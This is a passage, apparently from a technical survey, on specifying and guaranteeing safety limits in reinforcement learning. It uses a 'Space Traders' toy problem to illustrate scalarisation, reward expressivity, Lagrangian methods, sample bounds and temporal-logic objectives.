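Five of the nine policies are Pareto-optimal (TT, DT, TI, DI and II), but weighted sums can find only three of them. If each policy is plotted as a point, with success on one axis and mean time on the other, policies with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on w. Maximising the score means moving this line towards higher success and shorter times until it is about to leave the set of points, and the last point it touches is always an outer corner. Weighted sums miss DI because it lies in a dent between TI and II. At DI's success of 0.9, the straight line from TI to II passes through a mean time of 13, while DI takes 14.5.

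Ding and colleagues call this the fundamental disadvantage of linear scalarisation, which cannot find solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front. The policies it can find form a convex coverage set, a term used by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* and by others. Deschamps and colleagues warn that some papers use this term interchangeably with the Pareto set, although their methods can only return the smaller convex coverage set. A user who picks a policy from that smaller set would not learn that DI exists.

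A ship that randomises between TI and II can reach any point on the line between them. If it follows II one time in five and TI otherwise, its probability of success is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88, exactly as required. Its mean time is 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 11.2, which is faster than DI and the lowest mean time of any policy that meets the requirement. II and TI differ only on the first leg, so the ship needs to randomise only at A. This agrees with a theorem of Feinberg and Shwartz, which Geibel and Wysotzki cite. With one constraint, equal discount factors and a fixed starting state, there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, and there between only two actions.

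The weighted sum does not select this mixture either. At w = 90, TI, II and every mixture of them score 68, so maximising the sum does not favour the mixture that meets the requirement over TI, which doesn't. At any other weight, the mixture is not optimal. If an algorithm kept adjusting the weight around 90, the best policy would flip between TI and II.

Some users would reject the mixture anyway, because its 12% risk is only an average. Four missions in five teleport from A with a 15% risk, which is above the limit, and the fifth has no risk. Deschamps and colleagues describe a similar problem with a delivery truck that chooses at random each day which of two clients to serve. Over many days the clients get equal service, but on any given day one of them gets nothing and may end the contract. Deschamps and colleagues also note that randomised policies can be ethically questionable, or impossible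 to use, where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment. The mixture also has no margin for error. If teleporting from A worked 84% of the time instead of 85%, the mixture's success probability would fall to 0.872.

### Requirements that no single reward can express

A designer can also reward things other than success and time. A reward of 1 for going direct from A and 1 for going indirect from B gives DI a value of 1.9, while every other policy gets at most 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that every deterministic policy that does not change over time is optimal for some reward. But the designer has to know that DI is the right policy before writing the reward. The more useful question is whether a reward can express the requirement itself, so that the learner can work out the policy.

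Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward can capture, where a Markov reward is one that depends only on the current step. They found such tasks in each of the three kinds they considered: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible courses of events.

Space Traders is an example of the first kind. The acceptable deterministic policies are II, ID and DI, so the ship may go direct on one leg but not on both. No Markov reward makes exactly these three optimal. For DI and ID both to be optimal, going direct must be one of the best choices at A and also at B. A Markov reward at B does not depend on how the ship got there, so DD must be optimal too, although it succeeds with probability only 0.81. Abel and colleagues use the same reasoning for a problem with two states and two actions,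 in which the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

There are two ways around this example. One is to require only that the acceptable policies all score higher than the unacceptable ones, rather than tie for first place. A reward that subtracts 1 point for each direct leg and 10 for each teleport meets this requirement, with scores of 0 for II, −1 for ID and DI, and −1.9 for DD. But II scores highest, so an optimiser would again choose the slowest ship. The other way is to include more of the ship's history in the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple method of constructing states can resolve one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. In Space Traders, if the state at B records which route the ship took from A, the reward can penalise a second direct leg, and II, ID and DI then tie for first place.

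Abel and colleagues also found that such cases are common. They generated small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. For any finite environment, they give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But the algorithm needs the transition probabilities and a list of the acceptable policies, and someone with that list already knows which policies are safe and could pick one. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A designer who is unsure which environment the learner will face may therefore have no suitable reward to give it.

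Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about when a single Markov reward can rank all policies, including randomised ones, in the order the user wants. Their first theorem is that if any such reward exists, some weighted sum of the original rewards also produces that ranking. If a designer has ruled out every weighted sum, no other Markov reward will work either.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to constraints. Under their constrained objective, policies that miss the threshold rank by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it rank by the ordinary reward. In Space Traders, DI must then rank above II because it is faster, which requires a weight w on success below 75. II must rank above TI because TI misses the threshold, which requires a w above 90. No weighted sum satisfies both conditions, so no Markov reward produces the whole ranking. (The theorem is for discounted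 rewards, but a discount factor close to 1 barely changes these figures.) The conditions conflict because the user cares only about success when a policy is below the threshold and only about time when it is above, whereas a weighted sum trades one for the other at the same rate everywhere. Skalse and Abate show that the only exceptions are cases with no real conflict: every policy meets the threshold, no policy exceeds it, or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

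This theorem concerns the whole ranking of policies, so the best policy under a weighted sum can still be safe. With w = 100, for example, the best policy in Space Traders is II, which never fails. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. At w = 100, the reward ranks TI, which breaks the limit, above DI, which respects it. A learner that doesn't reach II could therefore settle on TI even though DI was available.

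Several rewards together can select sets of policies that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, there is a vector of rewards that separates that set from all other policies. A policy counts as acceptable if each entry of its value reaches a lower bound. In Space Traders, one entry is enough, which is success with a bound of 0.88. Such a bound has the same form as a constraint, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from expressing a threshold as a weighted sum.

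*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and determines, for every pair, whether one can express everything the other can. It shows that a policy's average score over its missions cannot express the requirement "a success rate of at least 0.88, with no credit for more", even if the designer can score each complete mission in any way, with full memory of what happened. If successful missions score higher than failed ones, a policy that succeeds more often always has a higher average.

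The objective is easy to express if the designer can apply a function after taking the average, for example one that equals 1 when the average success is at least 0.88 and 0 otherwise. The PCTL formula P≥0.88[F goal] does this by comparing a probability with a bound. But the average can't be calculated from a single mission, so the program cannot give this score as a reward when a mission ends. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms in their comparison are too hard to optimise in general, although they did not study how hard each one is.

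### Maximising a reward and staying within a limit

Mason and colleagues take the stronger position that their owners' constraints cannot go into a reward function, because a learner "aims to maximize its reward rather than to maintain it within a specified range". The theorems largely support them if there is only one reward. No single reward expresses a threshold, and in Space Traders the success of the best policy jumps from 0.85 to 1 as w passes 90.

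However, the owners' constraints are minimums rather than ranges. Owners who ask for a probability of at least 0.75 would not object to 0.9. A learner that overshoots a minimum still satisfies it but loses performance on the other objective, so the user of II has a ship that is slow but safe.

The argument also assumes that everything has to go into the same reward. A constrained decision process puts the limit on a separate cost, which removes the conflict. In Space Traders, the limit of 0.12 can apply to Geibel and Wysotzki's cost signal while the ship maximises its speed. Mason and colleagues list Geibel's 2006 method among those that support such limits, but criticise these methods for covering far fewer kinds of requirement than PCTL.

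Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea of a separate cost to any event the user cares about. In their example, an investor chooses between two plans. The first gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10. The second gains 20 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 20. Both have an expected return of 8, so maximising expected return does not favour either plan, even if the investor cannot afford to lose more than 15. An extra penalty on large losses would separate the plans, but Li and Czarnecki expect such penalties to be hard to choose in tasks like driving, where many risks conflict. They instead give each event its own 0-or-1 return, like Geibel and Wysotzki's cost signal, so that the user can limit its probability directly.

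A separate cost therefore solves the problem of stating the limit, but not of finding the policy. Geibel and Wysotzki's program checks the right number but still misses DI, because it considers only policies generated by a weighted sum.

### Penalties large enough to force compliance

A designer who wants a safe policy, even a slow one, can make the penalty weight w very large. In Space Traders, any w above 90 makes II the only optimal policy. The same approach works in any problem with finitely many deterministic policies and finite values. Let δ be the difference in success between the safest policies and the next safest, and let T be the largest difference in mean time between any two policies. Compared with a safest policy, a less safe one loses at least wδ from lower success and gains at most T from saved time, so it cannot be optimal if w is greater than T/δ. In Space Traders, δ is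 0.1 and T is 22, so any weight above 220 is certain to work. The true threshold of 90 is lower because the risky policies that save the most time also fail much more often.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2021 for agents that should follow ethical norms. As *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates it, if at least one ethical policy exists, then some weight on ethical behaviour makes every policy that maximises the weighted sum "ethical-optimal", meaning that it does as well as possible on the ordinary objective while behaving ethically. Because this holds for every maximising policy, the designer need not worry about ties like those at w = 90. The theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's because it concerns only the top-ranked policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues find the weight with convex hull value iteration,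 which computes the best achievable values for all weights at once.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit formula. In its introductory example, a robot loses 1 point for every step, and an unsafe state is nearer than the goal. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for any other step, the best policy is to walk into it, because that ends the episode sooner. When the robot's actions always work as intended, a penalty of more than 2 is enough to make going to the goal the best policy.

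For the general case, they define two quantities. The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, take the largest difference, over all starting states, in the probability of ending safely. C is the smallest of these numbers over all pairs. The penalty is then

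(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step. If R_min is already worse than this penalty, it takes the penalty's place. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any larger penalty, the best policy has the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards are within those bounds.

In Space Traders, the time rewards run from −12 to 0 and D is 2. DT and TT are the two policies hardest to tell apart, so C is 0.765 − 0.7225 = 0.0425. The formula gives a penalty of about 565, more than six times the required 90. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty leaves the best policy unsafe. This cannot hold for every individual task, since a penalty of 100 already makes II the best policy here.

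In the three-room building, a policy that visits only the first room is exactly as risky as one that visits only the second, so C is zero and the formula has no finite value. Yet any penalty above 8.26 makes the robot go straight to the goal.

Calculating C and D requires knowing how every policy behaves from every state, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues call impractical for larger problems even when the transition probabilities are known. Their program therefore sets C to 1, which they justify for deterministic environments, and estimates the rest from the learned value function. For Space Traders, the formula with C = 1 gives a penalty of only 24, at which the riskiest policy, TT, is the best. The program is supposed to correct a penalty that is too small by increasing it after each accident, but the theorem assumes the exact penalty, so it does not cover this estimate.

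The required weight also depends on where the agent might start. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a simulated agent that has its own destination but should also rescue people from drowning. A weight of 0.53 on ethical behaviour is enough if the agent always starts from the same state, but the weight has to be 3.56 if the agent must behave well from every state. The state that requires the highest weight is one in which the agent has almost reached its destination and must turn back for a rescue. A weight calculated from the usual starting state may therefore be too low if something unexpected puts the agent in an unusual position.

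Even a correct penalty of this kind selects a policy that minimises the risk, regardless of the limit ω. If the lowest possible risk is above ω, no penalty will produce a feasible policy. If it is well below ω, the penalty can sacrifice reward unnecessarily, as with the robot that goes straight to the goal and collects no flags.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Designers who want the car to move therefore have to choose an intermediate penalty, and any such penalty implies a crash rate that is acceptable under the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates these rates for published research. It reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation.

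Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher total to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. A learner that perfectly maximised one of these seven rewards would choose to drive and crash rather than stay parked, if those were its only options.

They then asked how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn more reward than driving it. Suppose a completed 1 km trip is worth 1, staying parked is worth 0 and a trip that ends in a crash is worth −100. Driving and parking then earn the same reward at 100 completed trips per crash, so driving earns more as long as the car goes more than about 100 km between crashes. Raising that threshold to 100,000 km would require a crash penalty about 100,000 times the value of a completed trip.

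Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allows a crash rate 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, for which real-world safety is the wrong standard.

These figures are the crash rates that the rewards tolerate, not measurements of how often the cars crash. If careful driving is only slightly slower, the best policy under a reward that tolerates a crash every 100 km may crash far less often. The audit does establish that the penalties in these papers were too small to rule out very dangerous driving.

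Small penalties have a practical purpose. Early in training the car drives badly, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

Knox and colleagues learned how eight of the reward functions were designed. In all eight cases, the designers had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the trained car drove to their satisfaction. Knox and colleagues warn that weights chosen this way may suit only the learning algorithm and training length used to tune them.

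## Theorems on what learning can promise

Even if the designer states the objective correctly, as a reward to maximise and a limit ω on the risk, the learner may return a policy that breaks the limit. How much one can prove about the returned policy depends mainly on what information the learner has about the system.

### When the model is known

If the system is small and its transition probabilities are known, no learning is necessary. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the standard exact method, which goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained decision processes. It searches over frequencies instead of policies. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the system takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ, and let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s. Up to a scaling factor, the problem is then to

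maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d,

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ T(s′, a′, s) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The third line requires the system to act in each state as often as it starts or arrives there. Every line is linear in x, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently at moderate sizes. Under the policy given by the solution, the system chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

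Space Traders has two states with three actions each, so there are six unknown frequencies. No discounting is needed because every mission ends. With a risk limit of 0.12, the optimal frequencies are 0.2 for the indirect route from A, 0.8 for teleporting from A, 0.88 for the indirect route from B, and zero for the other three. This solution is the mixture of II and TI that no weighted sum could single out, and its mean time is 11.2.

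The method works because Geibel and Wysotzki's cost signal turns the risk into an expected total, which is linear in the frequencies. Putting safety into a second reward therefore does not in itself rule out a guarantee. The proof is about the model, and it applies to the real system if the model is correct.

### Learning the multiplier

Without the transition probabilities, nobody can write down the third line of the program. Most methods then turn to the Lagrangian, which adds the slack in the constraint to the reward:

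L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(ω − ρ(π)),

where ρ(π) is the risk of policy π from the start. For a fixed multiplier λ, maximising L is an ordinary learning problem with a penalty of λ per error. Call the maximum d(λ). A feasible policy has a risk of at most ω, so the added term cannot lower its score, and d(λ) is never below the value of the best feasible policy. The lowest point of d is the tightest such bound. The duality gap is the difference between that point and the true optimum.

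In Space Traders, J is minus the mean time and λ serves as the weight w on success. The bound d(λ) is −9.45 at λ = 60, −10.9 at 80, −11.2 at 90 and −10.0 at 100. It is lowest at λ = 90, where it equals the value of the optimal mixture, so the gap is zero. If randomised policies are not allowed, the best feasible policy is DI, with a value of −14.5, and the gap is 3.3.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for discounted problems if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The proof again uses the frequencies. When randomised policies are allowed, any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can also be achieved by some policy, so the set of achievable values is convex.

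This is good news for the search over λ, because d is a convex function with one variable per constraint, and simple downhill steps find its minimum. Each round of the method has three steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the reward with the current penalty λ.
2. Measure its risk.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(risk − ω), or with zero if that is negative.

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The next table shows the method in Space Traders with η = 10, assuming perfect training and measurements.

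| Round | λ at the start | Best policy | Risk | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0 | TI | 0.15 | 89.3 |
| 2 | 89.3 | TI | 0.15 | 89.6 |
| 3 | 89.6 | TI | 0.15 | 89.9 |
| 4 | 89.9 | TI | 0.15 | 90.2 |
| 5 | 90.2 | II | 0.00 | 89.0 |

After round 5 the cycle starts again. Over a full cycle, the average risk is exactly 0.12 and the average time is 11.2, so the sequence as a whole is optimal. But no single round produces a policy with those figures. An engineer who stops at a random round has a four in five chance of deploying TI, which breaks the limit. Shrinking the steps over time makes λ settle at 90, but the policy still does not settle.

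### Averages without a policy

In Space Traders the engineer could at least fall back on II, but *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with no such fallback. An agent moves between a base and two regions it must monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise be at the base as much as possible. Tossing a coin at every move solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

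The agent now earns a reward of 1 per step at the base, λ₁ in region 1 and λ₂ in region 2. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays in region 1 forever. At the optimal multipliers, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the coin-tossing policy is optimal, but so is one that never visits region 2. Although the duality gap is zero here too, knowing the optimal multipliers does not help the agent choose a policy.

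Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because a constrained decision process often needs a randomised policy, whereas an ordinary one always has a deterministic optimal policy. When randomisation is needed, several policies must tie for best at the optimal multiplier.

Their remedy is to train a policy that takes the multipliers λ as an extra input, so that the agent learns the best behaviour for every penalty, and to keep adjusting λ while the agent is in use. The multipliers then record how far the agent has fallen behind in each region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, and that its reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. They assume that some policy meets the requirements with room to spare, that rewards are bounded and that the measurements are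 unbiased.

A long-run average suits monitoring, because the agent can make up tomorrow for a region it neglected today, but it suits accidents much less well. Suppose a Space Traders fleet uses this method with η = 10, updates λ after each mission and starts from λ = 0, as in the published algorithm. At λ = 0 the best policy is TT, which is also the riskiest. A lost ship raises λ by 8.8 and a safe return lowers it by 1.2, so the fleet switches to TI only after roughly 40 missions and 11 lost ships. The theorem still holds, because a finite number of early losses doesn't change an average over infinitely many missions.

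One could instead save the policy from every round and pick one at random for each mission. This recovers the optimal mixture in Space Traders, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical for neural networks because it requires storing the whole sequence of policies. Many practical algorithms also update the policy and λ together instead of retraining the policy in every round, so the policy lags behind changes in λ. In one run of the monitoring problem, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 practice runs, but the policy responded only after about 390,000.

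### From the limit to a finite number of samples

So far each round has ended with a perfectly trained policy and an exact risk. Convergence theorems such as the one for Q-learning guarantee this only in the limit, and do not show how good the policy is after any finite number of steps.

A stronger result is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the theorem gives a number of samples after which the policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Efficient algorithms of this kind exist for discounted rewards, as Alur, Bansal and colleagues note in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

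For several rewards, Zhou, Chen and Gu (2020), in *Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models*, give such a bound. Their algorithm samples every action in every state N times, builds a model from the results and computes the best values for all weights at once. With m objectives, S states and A actions, it is enough to take

N ≈ (c₁m / ε²(1 − γ)³) × log(c₂mSA / δ(1 − γ)ε),

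where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The proof assumes known rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that can start from any state. With two objectives, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the first factor alone is 200 million times the constant.

Even then, the bound applies to the weighted score, not the risk. At a weight of 90 in Space Traders, TI and II have the same score, so an algorithm can get the score exactly right and still report a risk of 0 for a policy whose risk is 0.15. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two different sets of values can be at distance zero in their measure.

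A bound for the constrained problem has to control the error in the risk itself. Suppose the learned model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.01 in total variation, meaning that the probability of any event is off by at most 0.01. If the model and the real system start in the same state and follow the same policy, their random moves can be paired so that, while they remain in the same state, they separate with probability at most 0.01 per step. Over 16 steps, the chance that they ever separate is at most 16 × 0.01 = 0.16, so the model's estimate of the risk is off by at most 0.16. A tighter bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.149.

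A simple example reaches that worst case. If the real system has a 1% chance of an error at every step and the model has none, the estimated risk is 0 but the true risk is 0.149. The policy would meet the 0.13 limit from Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world in the model but exceed it in the real system.

The same argument gives a finite-sample guarantee. In Space Traders, each of the six actions either succeeds or fails. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency differs from the true probability, about 27,400 trials of each action put all six estimates within 0.01 of the truth with 95% confidence. A mission has two legs, so the estimated risk of any policy is within 0.02 of its true risk. If the designer solves the linear program on the learned model with a risk limit of 0.10 instead of 0.12, the resulting policy meets the true limit of 0.12 with 95% confidence.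 This safety margin raises the mean time from 11.2 to about 13. The bound covers all policies at once, so searching through many of them does not weaken it.

This takes about 164,000 trials for a problem with two decisions. The number grows quickly with the length of the task, because a longer task permits less error per step, and the number of trials grows with the inverse square of that error. With 1,000 combinations of state and action, two outcomes each and 16 steps, keeping the margin at 0.02 takes about 3.4 million trials per combination. The argument also requires a simulator or a real system in which failed trials are acceptable.

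A designer might prefer to require that the policy respect the limit under every model consistent with the data. The duality gap may then no longer be zero. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with one uncertain transition probability, in which the gap disappears only when that probability is known exactly. Methods that rely on a multiplier can therefore fall short of the optimum even with perfect training.

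Other bounds cover the whole learning run. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) keeps a running total of the constraint in the state and changes the reward with that total. The change in reward stays bounded, whereas an earlier method imposed an infinite penalty once the total crossed the limit. The proof uses this to bound both the reward lost during learning and the accumulated violation over the run, but these bounds do not identify a single policy that is safe to keep.

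### Requirements without a deadline

The error bound above grows with the number of steps. With an error of 0.01 per step, it reaches 0.95 after 300 steps, and it gives no guarantee for a system that runs forever. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no better analysis can overcome this limitation in general.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of a system. It uses F for "eventually", as PCTL does, and G for "always", so "never enter an error state" is G ¬error. The learner must maximise the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

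Yang and colleagues' example has two possible worlds. In both, the agent starts in a state g with two actions. One action can lead to a good state h and the other to a bad state q. Each succeeds in moving the agent with probability p and otherwise leaves it in g. The two worlds differ only in which action leads to which state. An agent that always takes the action leading to h never enters q, while one that always takes the other action is certain to enter q eventually, however small p is.

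Until the agent sees a move out of g, it cannot tell the worlds apart and can only guess. The chance of seeing no such move in N samples is (1 − p)ᴺ. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, that is 22 samples if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough. A simulator that can start from any state does not change this.

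The general theorem is that a formula has an efficient PAC algorithm for all environments if and only if one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies it. "Never enter an error state" and "eventually reach the goal" both fail this condition. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for these two kinds of requirement. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on the two-world example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

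A deadline removes the difficulty because it makes very rare transitions unimportant. Suppose the agent only has to stay out of q for 1,000 steps, with a tolerance of 0.01. If p is below about 0.00001, even the bad action enters q with probability less than 0.01, so either choice is acceptable. If p is larger, 229,000 samples are enough to keep the probability of a wrong choice below 0.05. The same sample size therefore works for every p. The feed tank runs for a fixed number of steps, so it falls under this easier case.

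Yang and colleagues list other ways around this limit. The user can state a minimum for all non-zero transition probabilities. If that minimum is 0.01, 230 samples are enough in the two-world example. An algorithm can also report the best tolerance it achieved in the time available, but that tolerance may be 1, which is no guarantee.

The theorem does not rule out learning such requirements in the limit, and much later work has sought rewards for them. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, gives the right optimal policy for "eventually reach the goal" under all transition probabilities. The same holds for "never enter an error state".

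Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with γ = 0.99. It can keep trying a stiff door that opens with probability 0.01 per attempt, which eventually gets it through with certainty. Or it can jump through a window, which works at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise traps it permanently. The door has a discounted value of about 0.50 and the window 0.6, so the robot jumps. Raising γ to 0.9999 would make it choose this door, but it would still jump if the door were stiff enough.

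Long-run average rewards avoid this problem for both requirements. For the goal, the robot gets 1 for every step after it has reached the goal. For safety, it gets 1 for every step until it enters an error state and 0 afterwards. The expected average is then exactly the probability of satisfying the requirement. Geibel and Wysotzki's undiscounted cost is also exact, but the two-world example still applies to both encodings.

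For more complicated formulas, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through the task. The learner's state includes the automaton's state, and the reward comes from repeatedly completing the parts of the task. They show that the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula converges to the maximum possible, but only in the limit, and that maximum may be below what the user requires.

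*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to systems that run continuously without being reset. Its algorithm converges in an unknown environment and can also maximise an ordinary reward among the policies that best satisfy the formula. But the method covers only formulas that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as "return to the charging station again and again". It does not cover "never enter an error state", which a single visit violates. The proof for the basic case also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and an irreversible accident breaks this assumption.

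### Guarantees from partial knowledge

A user who knows something about the system in advance can get a guarantee that holds from the first episode. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) considers a drone that must complete pick-ups and deliveries by a deadline and should otherwise fly over places worth observing. The delivery task is the constraint, and it must be met with a required probability. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, only which moves are possible and which of them succeed with probability at least 1 − ε.

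The algorithm is a modified Q-learning. Its state includes the drone's position, its progress through the task and the time left. Before each action, the algorithm computes a lower bound on the probability of still finishing on time from the possible next states. If the bound would drop below the required probability, the drone stops exploring and heads for the nearest point at which the task is complete.

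For instance, suppose every move succeeds with probability at least 0.9 and a failed move takes the drone at most one step further away. The user requires the drone to finish on time with probability at least 0.9, and it is two steps from the finish with six moves left. After one exploratory move, it could be three steps away with five moves left, and it would still finish on time with probability at least 0.926, so it may explore. If it were two steps away with only four moves left, exploring could leave it three steps away with three moves left, and the bound would fall to 0.729. It must then head straight for the finish, which it reaches on time with probability at least 0.956.

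*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) avoids the large state that this method requires. Before each episode, the agent chooses at random between a fixed policy that pursues the constraint and a learning policy that pursues only reward. At first it always chooses the fixed policy, then chooses it less often as it learns how often that policy succeeds. If the fixed policy satisfies the constraint 95% of the time and the user requires 75%, the agent needs to follow it in only 79% of episodes, even if the other policy always fails. The guarantee is an average over the random choice, and the agent has no protection in the remaining 21% of episodes.

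Lin and colleagues remark that a guarantee from the first episode is impossible without prior knowledge of the transitions, since the learner has no data yet. The guarantee can also fail if that knowledge is inaccurate. If wind lowers the drone's success rate from 0.9 to 0.8 per move, its chance of finishing from two steps away with four steps left can fall to 0.845, below the required 0.9, and the algorithm's calculation would not show the drop.

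### What neural networks remove from the proofs

The linear program and the sample bounds above assume a finite number of states, with a separate table entry for each. A robot with continuous joint angles needs a neural network instead, which can represent only some policies.

Paternain and colleagues show that this need not matter much in principle. Suppose that for any policy, the network can produce action probabilities that differ from it by a total of at most ε in every state. Then the optimum of the dual problem falls by at most

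(B₀ + λ*B) × ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest values of the reward and of the constraint signal. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because small errors in the policy accumulate over time, much as errors in a model do. The multiplier λ* belongs to a stricter problem, in which each limit is tighter by Bε/(1 − γ). For a risk limit of 0.12 and γ = 0.99, that tightening is 100ε. If ε is above 0.0012, the stricter limit is below zero, no policy can meet it, λ* is infinite and the bound is empty.

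Paternain and colleagues also point out that most networks in use are not this flexible, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. For a car approaching an obstacle, a single bell curve cannot represent an even choice between passing on the left and passing on the right, because the most likely action would be to drive straight ahead.

Representing a good policy is easier than finding one. The convergence theorem for the multiplier assumes that training always gets within some δ of the best score for the current penalty, but no general theorem ensures this for neural networks. A policy that scores slightly below the best can also be much riskier. In Space Traders at λ = 90, II and TI score 68 and TT scores 65, so a learner within 3 points of the best could return TT, whose risk is 0.28. Kazemi and colleagues cite related work showing that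 over long horizons, the differences between the best action and the others can become too small for a network to resolve.

Under these assumptions, Paternain and colleagues bound the number of multiplier updates for a single constraint by (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηε), where λ₀ is the starting value, λ* is now the network's own optimal multiplier and ε is the desired accuracy. With λ₀ = 0, λ* = 90, η = 10 and ε = 1, this gives at most 405 updates, each of which includes a full training run. The theorem does not limit how many samples those runs need. It shows that d(λ) ends up near the optimal value but not whether the last network is TI or II, so the user has to test or check the network itself.

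## Experiments on problems small enough to calculate the true answer

The theorems do not show what a real learning program does in a limited number of episodes. Experiments can, and their results are easiest to interpret when the problem is small enough to calculate the risk and value of every policy that matters. Experimenters can then compare the learner's final policy with the right answer and trace any mistake to the objective, the algorithm or noise in the estimates. Nobody knows the best policy for a humanoid robot, so a poor result there could have any of these causes.

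### A grid with two goals

Geibel and Wysotzki tested their search over the value weight ξ on a six-by-six grid. The 11 squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is in the top right corner, far from the error states, and the other is next to error states on both edges. The robot can move in four directions, but 21% of its moves take it in one of the three it did not choose. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching either goal, and the only penalty for an error is losing the chance of that reward. Because γ = 0.9, reaching a goal sooner is worth more. The risk limit ω is 0.13 for every starting square outside the error states.

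| Policy | Mean value | Squares with a risk above 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk (ξ = 0) | 0.442 | 11 |
| Result of the search (ξ = 0.64) | not reported | 11 |
| Maximum value | 0.46 | 13 |

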